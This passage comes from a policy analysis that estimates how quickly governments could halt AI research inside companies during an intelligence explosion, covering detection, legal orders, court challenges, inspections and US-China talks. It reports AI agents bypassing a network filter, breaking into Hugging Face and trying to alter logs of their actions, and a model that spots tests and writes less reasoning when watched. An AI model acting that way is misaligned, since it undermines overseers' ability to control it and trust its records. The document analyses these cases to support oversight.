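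None of these findings includes a measured time. Exercises are a poor source for one anyway, because the organisers control the timing. The European sessions each had two turns and fifteen to twenty players, none of whom had to answer to shareholders or a court. Chan and colleagues recommend war games that simulate an intelligence explosion, and cite RAND's Cyber Surprise scenario of March 2026 among the existing exercises. They also want governments to keep emergency plans for loss of control over AI. In *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025) similarly advise officials to agree in advance on how they will make decisions about AI-enabled cyberattacks.

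### What the company must switch off

An order to stop research has to define what counts as research. Besides training runs, the company would have to stop smaller experiments, the automated production of training data, and the AI agents that plan experiments and write code. If the agents kept working while training was off, they could accumulate improvements for the next run, and the halt would delay the next model without stopping much of the research behind it.

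OpenAI's pause in September 2026 gives an idea of how fast a willing company can act. The trigger came on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools.

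On this account, OpenAI took at most five days after the incident to say it intended a general pause, though the last machine may have stopped later. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026), instead tied the pause to incidents during the summer. If those incidents were the cause, OpenAI took weeks or months to respond.

The terms of the pause suggest that an order could ban all tool use by the most capable models, so officials would not have to decide which uses count as research. People could still ask such a model questions, but it could not run code or operate a computer. The ban would be very disruptive, because if it covered customers, it would also stop their coding agents.

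A narrower order would have to separate research from ordinary use of the same machines. A main training run is fairly easy to recognise, because thousands of chips exchange data almost constantly for weeks. Companies usually serve customers with much smaller groups of chips that work independently. But AI agents that do research run in much the same way as customers' agents, so to someone who can see only the chips, an agent writing code for the company's next experiment looks much like one writing code for a bank.

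AI researchers would be easy to hide because they would account for a small share of a company's output. On the token figures given earlier, the equivalent of 1.8 million researchers would use about 9% of the tokens OpenAI can generate each day. If the company concealed a tenth of this activity, less than 1% of its total output, it would have the equivalent of 90 times its human research staff. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Large experiments would be harder to conceal, so inspectors would do better to look for those.

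The company has a simpler task, since it usually knows which team started each job. Honest managers could probably stop the research jobs within hours and leave customers' jobs running. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments plan selective halts in advance with AI companies and data-centre operators, so that an order could pause specific research workloads. They also suggest running some automated research on isolated networks. This would also help with a halt, because inspectors would know which machines to watch.

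### How inspectors would confirm it

Inspectors could interview staff and compare the company's records of computing jobs with its electricity use and network traffic. The records alone would not be enough, because even an honest company might unknowingly give inspectors false ones. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, for example, tried to alter the records of their own actions.

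How long it takes to stop AI research inside a company depends mainly on whether inspectors are already there. Chan and colleagues point to two American regulators as models: the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps resident inspectors at power plants, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises banks. A resident inspector would know what normal activity looks like and might confirm a halt within days, but this is a guess because nobody has tried it at an AI company.

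An inspector starting from scratch would need far longer. METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks, even with the company's cooperation. Confirming that machines have stopped is easier than measuring how fast research is accelerating, but a company that wanted to hide something would make confirmation harder.

Independent inspections also protect companies from the government. Chan and colleagues warn that officials could abuse a badly designed power by slowing every company except a favourite. Companies that suspected this would have a reason to resist, but inspectors could reassure them that their rivals had stopped too.

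### Seventeen days in court

A company ordered to stop its research can challenge the order in court, whether or not it complies in the meantime. A court can act within weeks. On 9 March 2026, Anthropic challenged its designation as a supply-chain risk, which can shut a supplier out of US defence work, and a federal judge suspended the designation 17 days later, on 26 March.

If a company kept working until a judge ruled, a case at that speed would delay the halt by 17 days even if the government won. If the company obeyed while it sued, research would stop at once but might restart after 17 days. The June controls lasted 18 days, so a challenge filed on the day of the order and moving at the same speed would have been decided only a day before the government lifted them. A judge may issue a temporary restraining order sooner, within a day or two.

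The March case is an imperfect guide to a halt under export controls. The 2018 law behind those controls exempts decisions made under it from the usual procedure for challenging government agencies, so a company would have to argue that the order violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers the law grants. A judge might also hesitate to let research restart if the government claimed the research could cause a catastrophe.

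But a judge would want to see the evidence, and a fast decision leaves little time to prepare it. Anthropic said in June that it had not received detailed written support for the government's position, according to Greenberg Traurig. Officials who skip the written case to save a few days risk a court overturning the halt.

The table combines these times for a single company. The prepared case assumes that officials have a plan, inspectors on site and a legal power that clearly covers research, and that the company complies. In the unprepared case, officials have none of these, and the company refuses to stop until it loses in court.

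| Stage | Prepared | Unprepared | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | 1 day | 11 weeks | June order; METR's study of Anthropic |
| Order | Hours | 45 days | June order; Patriot Act |
| Court case before compliance | None | 17 days | Supply-chain-risk case |
| Switching off | 5 hours to 5 days | 5 days | June order; OpenAI's pause |
| Total after detection | 1½ to 6 days | Nearly 5 months | Sum of the rows above |
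| Confirmation afterwards | A few days | 11 weeks | Guess; METR's study of Anthropic |

The unprepared total is far from a worst case, because it assumes that Congress would act as fast as it did after the September 2001 attacks, when it had a visible enemy and little opposition. The prepared total may allow too little time for the decision, since the officials in June were withdrawing two products, not closing a company's research. The time needed to switch off the machines matters least. Most of the difference between the totals comes from judging the evidence and finding a legal power, and governments could do much of both in advance.

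### The slowest necessary participant

Stopping one company would not end the danger if others could take its place. Suppose three companies are close enough to full automation to pose that danger, and they take 1, 5 and 30 days to stop. The halt latency for the group is then 30 days, because research continues until the slowest company stops. If each company waits for proof that the previous one has stopped before starting its own halt, the delays add up to 36 days, plus the time for the checks.

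The more companies that have to stop, the more likely it is that at least one will be slow. If each of six companies has a 90% chance of stopping within a week, and the chances are independent, there is only a 53% chance that all six will stop within a week.

A halt must include every developer that could cause the same harm before the halt ends. A company two years behind could keep working through a one-month pause without much risk. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate by Edwards and Emberson (2026) that open models, which anyone can download, are about four months behind the best closed ones. A halt longer than that would have to include many more developers, some of them in China.

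In late September, the United States and China announced a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also announced a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical descriptions from the two governments, except that they disagree over whether to call the technology "SI" or "AI".

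If an American company's agents broke into Chinese infrastructure on their own, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Washington could use the channel to explain that no one had ordered an attack. Either side might also use it to report that it had halted its research. But the published descriptions include no commitment by either country to stop anything or to let inspectors verify a halt. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked before the November summit what would count as an incident and who would answer at each end. It is unclear whether faster research inside a company would count if nobody had been hurt.

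Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, 55 days after the White House announced the channel. They promised closer cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that they also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks includes that understanding, according to VOA, and it has little to do with how companies develop AI.

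The two presidents planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". A joint halt might not need a treaty, but the two governments would still have to agree on what must stop, and each would have to believe that the other had stopped it. At the pace of that autumn's talks, they would probably need months to settle the terms, and an American halt that waited for China would take at least as long.

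## Setting the durations side by side

What a slow halt costs depends on how far AI advances before the work stops. If hardware stays fixed and software supplied half of recent progress, a short formula converts delay into progress:

progress during the delay = length of the delay × speed-up of software ÷ 2

At the median speed-up of 8, AI makes four years of ordinary progress in each calendar year. A one-month delay corresponds to about four months of ordinary progress, and a six-month delay to about two years. At a speed-up of 32, the same delays correspond to about sixteen months and eight years. The table also includes conversions of the two totals estimated above for a halt at a single company, with and without preparation.

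| Delay | Speed-up of 2 | Speed-up of 8 | Speed-up of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 days (prepared halt) | 6 days | 24 days | 3 months |
| 1 month | 1 month | 4 months | 16 months |
| Nearly 5 months (unprepared halt) | Nearly 5 months | 19 months | 6 years |
| 6 months | 6 months | 2 years | 8 years |

Davidson and Houlden use a rough estimate by Ryan Greenblatt to illustrate what six years of progress might mean. A company that began with 30,000 AI researchers as capable as top human experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, could end with 30 million superintelligent ones thinking 120 times as fast. An unprepared government in the last column would be trying to stop AI systems very different from those its officials first noticed.

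These figures are based on a constant pace of progress. In the median case, where the returns to research (r) start at 1.2, that is a fair approximation for a six-month delay, giving 2 years of progress rather than 2.4. For a two-year delay, it overestimates progress, giving 8 years rather than 5.9, because progress slows as software nears its ceiling.

Steep acceleration changes the result much more. Suppose software again starts at eight times its old pace, but r starts at 3.6, the top of the range. AI then makes about 5 months of progress during a one-month delay instead of 4, and 13 months during a two-month delay instead of 8. After three months it has made more than ten years of progress instead of one, a pace too fast for real experiments. Whenever progress accelerates, AI advances most in the last week of a delay, and saving a week at any stage, whether in detection, in a meeting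 or in court, removes that last week.

### Four explosions and four latencies

The grid below assumes that a serious harm can no longer be prevented once AI is one year of progress past full automation, so the halt window closes at that point. The one-year figure is arbitrary, and other harms would have different thresholds.

The fast case starts at 32 times the old pace of software progress and the median case at 8 times. The compute-limited case also starts at 8 times, but labour substitutes poorly for compute (an elasticity of substitution of 0.83). The last case adds a one-year ramp before the median explosion, and both the window and the latency run from the start of the ramp. Brackets show how far past full automation AI has advanced when the work stops.

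| Explosion | Halt window | 5 days | 4 weeks | 6 months | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 3 weeks | In time (3 months) | Late (1.4 years) | Late (5.9 years) | Late (7.2 years) |
| Median | 2.7 months | In time (3 weeks) | In time (4 months) | Late (2.4 years) | Late (5.9 years) |
| Limited by compute | 4.5 months | In time (3 weeks) | In time (3 months) | Late (1.2 years) | Late (2.2 years) |
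| One-year ramp, then median | 14.7 months | In time (none) | In time (none) | In time (none) | Late (4.4 years) |

These latencies include the detection lag. A prepared government, which needs up to six days after detection, could take about two weeks to notice the fast explosion, or eleven weeks to notice the median one, and still respond in time. An unprepared government needs nearly five months after detection, so even if it noticed at once, it would be late in both cases. It would also be late in the compute-limited case, but only by about a week.

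The last row depends on when officials notice the ramp. If they took thirteen months, the lag seen at Anthropic, a prepared government would stop the work about six weeks before the window closed, and an unprepared one would stop it three months after. If they took six months, even the unprepared government would stop it in time.

If the harm requires three years of progress past full automation instead of one, four more halts arrive in time: the four-week halt in the fast case, the six-month halt in the median case, and both slower halts in the compute-limited case.

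The grid also assumes that every company capable of causing the harm stops on schedule. If just one company took 30 days to stop, the halt would be late in the fast case.

### Making the window longer

A government can also try to slow the explosion before it has to stop it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law requiring companies to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend it.

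*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports modelling by the AI Futures Project in which such a wait delays full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The modelling generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A 14-day wait, which Anthropic has agreed to try, would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if the company kept it up throughout.

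These medians suggest that the longer wait would add roughly one and a half to three months between the milestones. If it added as much to the halt window in the median case, the window would grow from 2.7 months to between four and six, about as long as an unprepared halt takes after detection.

Lifland's model gives a delay of only two or three days if a company postpones a main training run by six weeks but continues its research, although he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. A government that stopped the visible training run but left the AI researchers working would gain very little time.

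Amodei and Lifland disagree about whether to go further. Amodei calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes it would let authoritarian states build advanced AI first and that companies can build it safely. Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States negotiates with China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead.

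### The argument that governments would be too slow

The pessimistic argument has four premises:

- A software-only intelligence explosion would last only months.
- The government would learn of it late.
- Deciding on a halt and enforcing it would take further months.
- A late halt would be worthless.

If all four hold, no government could stop the explosion in time to do any good. They are not equally secure.

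The claim that the explosion would last only months is weaker than its defenders often suppose, because r may be below 1 and scarce compute could stretch three years of progress over many calendar years. But the argument depends only on the halt window being short, which is easier to defend. In almost every version of the model described above, the first year's worth of progress after full automation takes three to eight months. It takes about a year if returns are very low or the initial speed-up is small.

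Some harms may not require an intelligence explosion. In September, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months, powerful enough misaligned agents might create persistent botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. If he is right, the halt window for that harm has already opened.

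### Learning of it late

Under present rules, governments would probably discover a software-only intelligence explosion late. *When AI Builds AI*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the companies' disclosures about automated AI research "patchy, voluntary releases".

Fist and Khan point out that companies also appear to use their best models internally for weeks to months before release. At a speed-up of 8, two months of internal use would hide eight months of progress from anyone who judged the pace by released models.

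The best reply is that governments can start reacting during the ramp-up. Inside Anthropic, the signs were plain by autumn 2026. The Indian Express reports that employees who used the company's most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months before. People judge their own productivity badly, and the figures come from interviews and informal polls, so the 12-fold estimate is unreliable. The doubling within months is harder to dismiss, and an official with access to the polls would have had a reason to ask for better data.

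The ramp was also incomplete. In a statement reproduced by Chan and Huamani, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic noted METR's conclusion that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, according to Amodei. The technology itself doesn't cause the detection lag, which could shrink from a year to weeks if evaluators are allowed to tell the government what they see and other companies admit them too.

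### Taking months to act

Anthropic carried out the June 2026 order within hours, so governments do not always need months to react. Officials can also do much of the slower work in advance.

Amodei supports part of that preparation. He wants the government to be able to block internal training and use of frontier models that pose an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary decisions. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power but doubts that any procedure can avoid contested judgement calls, because the science of risk assessment is too immature. A procedure with hearings and deadlines could also take longer than the one day officials needed in June.

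AI could also speed up government work, and Chan and colleagues recommend bringing AI systems safely into policymaking as one way to shorten response times. If AI tools cut the eleven-week assessment in the unprepared case to one week and nothing else changed, the total time after detection would fall from nearly five months to about two and a half. That would be just short enough to fit within the median explosion, with about eight days left for detection.

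That example is optimistic. AI can read logs and draft an order, but it cannot make a reluctant president sign the order or make a judge rule faster. The government would probably rent its AI tools from the companies it was investigating. Chan and colleagues also consider reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem and report that recent systems have become harder to oversee.

Being able to act quickly does not help if the government does not want to stop the research.

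### Whether a late halt is worthless

This premise is the weakest, because a halt that comes too late to prevent one harm may still prevent others. In the median case, AI makes 2.4 years' worth of progress in the first six months after full automation and 4.4 years' worth in the first twelve, so a halt at six months would still prevent any harm that depends on the additional two years' worth of progress.

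A late halt would also let defences catch up. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but viruses copy themselves and spread, while people have to manufacture vaccines, distribute them and give them to patients one at a time. If AI research stopped after a model had become good at designing viruses, that model would remain dangerous, but vaccine makers would no longer face threats that improved faster than they could build factories. A halt would help less in cybersecurity, where AI can speed up both attack and defence.

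The premise does hold for harms that sustain themselves, such as those from AI systems that have already escaped.

### Resistance and concealment

All these responses assume that officials can find out what is going on and that their orders take effect, and AI systems might interfere with both. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in which the model could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it. When told that somebody was reading its written reasoning, it wrote much less. An inspector who relies on tests and written reasoning therefore has less evidence than before, and would need longer to reach a conclusion that could survive in court. Neither result shows that Astra was hiding a plan.

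OpenAI released Astra even though the testers had said they couldn't tell whether it was safe, according to Rodriguez. She argues that a company that holds back loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals every week. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. Competition does not rule out restraint, since OpenAI did pause its largest training run for a few weeks over Astra's hacking ability, but a company can end a voluntary pause.

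A halt could lose much of its effect if a company evaded even part of it. Suppose a company reports that it has stopped but secretly keeps a tenth of its AI researchers and a tenth of its experimental compute running. On Davidson and Houlden's central values, cutting both inputs tenfold slows software progress only about fourfold, because fewer researchers duplicate less of one another's work. Software that had been improving at eight times its old pace would still improve at twice that pace. Progress that would have taken three months would take a year, so the order would only have slowed development while creating a false sense of safety.

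Hiding a tenth of the experiments would be difficult with inspectors on site and much easier without them. Concealment therefore strengthens the pessimistic argument mainly where governments have not prepared.

### Why Chan and colleagues want preparation now

Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, call for preparation "in advance" and warn that "the window for action may close" once an explosion begins. Olson (2026) reported on the paper under the headline *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*.

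Speed is only one of their reasons. Legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to build, so work that starts when dangerous capabilities arrive will finish too late. As AI takes over more of the research during the explosion, human researchers also have fewer chances to notice problems and may lose the expertise to fix them. A government that waits for clearer evidence could find fewer people able to explain it.

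The institutions that would order a halt could weaken too. Chan and colleagues worry that someone with secret access to the most advanced systems could use them to target and persuade key decision-makers. Rival states might threaten or take pre-emptive action if they feared one country was about to gain a decisive military lead. Officials would then have to manage an international crisis while deciding what to do about the company.

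The paper gives governments three priorities: seeing how far companies have automated AI research, developing ways to steer and constrain an explosion, and preparing society to adapt. Besides the measures described earlier, it suggests conditions that companies must meet before continuing development, and limits on how much capabilities may rise within a given period. It also suggests that countries make clear in advance whether and how they would deter one another from scaling up automated AI research. Chan and colleagues want governments to weigh these powers against the risk of abuse and the harm of delaying benefits such as medical cures.

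They give no estimate of how long a halt would take, but the grid supports their conclusion. In the median case, a halt comes with weeks to spare if governments have prepared and months late if they haven't. Preparation helps least if the harm comes within days of full automation, or if officials refuse to use the powers they have.

Fist and Khan are less certain but reach a similar position. They cannot rule out weekly or even daily jumps as large as the one Anthropic's Mythos made in hacking ability. They recommend policies that would do little damage if the danger proved overblown. Better reporting and a written emergency plan fit that description better than a power to close laboratories, which a government could misuse even if no explosion came.

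### If no explosion is near

All of this matters less if the sceptics are right. The economics writer Noah Smith summarises their case on his blog, Noahpinion. Ramez Naam argues that AI can still automate only short stretches of research, that further acceleration would need exponentially more compute and money, and that swarms of agents are less effective than many people believe. Theo Jaffee adds that, in OpenAI's own data, AI fails to fully automate even some smaller research tasks. Smith also cites the diminishing returns that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found.

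On the other side, Smith cites METR's findings and an argument by Dwarkesh Patel. Patel expects an automated researcher that works ten times as fast as a person, day and night, to do about 50 times as much work in a week. This estimate covers only the amount of labour, while the sceptics doubt how much progress that labour would produce.

If they are right, slow government does much less harm. Even at twice the old pace, which METR found at Anthropic, AI would make between nine and ten months of progress in the nearly five months an unprepared government would need to halt it, compared with 19 months of progress in the median explosion. Officials could wait for firmer evidence and correct their mistakes as they went.

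Smith doubts that the debate is useful even if an explosion is possible. He thinks that governments could slow AI if they became frightened enough but could never stop it, because its advantages are too great. Halving the pace would then only postpone the explosion, for example from 2028 to 2030 or from 2032 to 2037. He also doubts that an explosion would be clearly more dangerous than ordinary progress, which in three years took AI from failing at simple addition to solving problems that no mathematician could.

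Smith's dates support delay more strongly than he allows. Two extra years are longer than all but the longest halt latency in the grid, and California took only about one year to pass a frontier AI law and bring it into force. A government that used the time to place inspectors and settle its legal powers could cut its halt latency from months to days before the explosion began. And if ordinary progress is as dangerous as Smith suggests, governments will need to be able to stop an AI company quickly even if no explosion comes.
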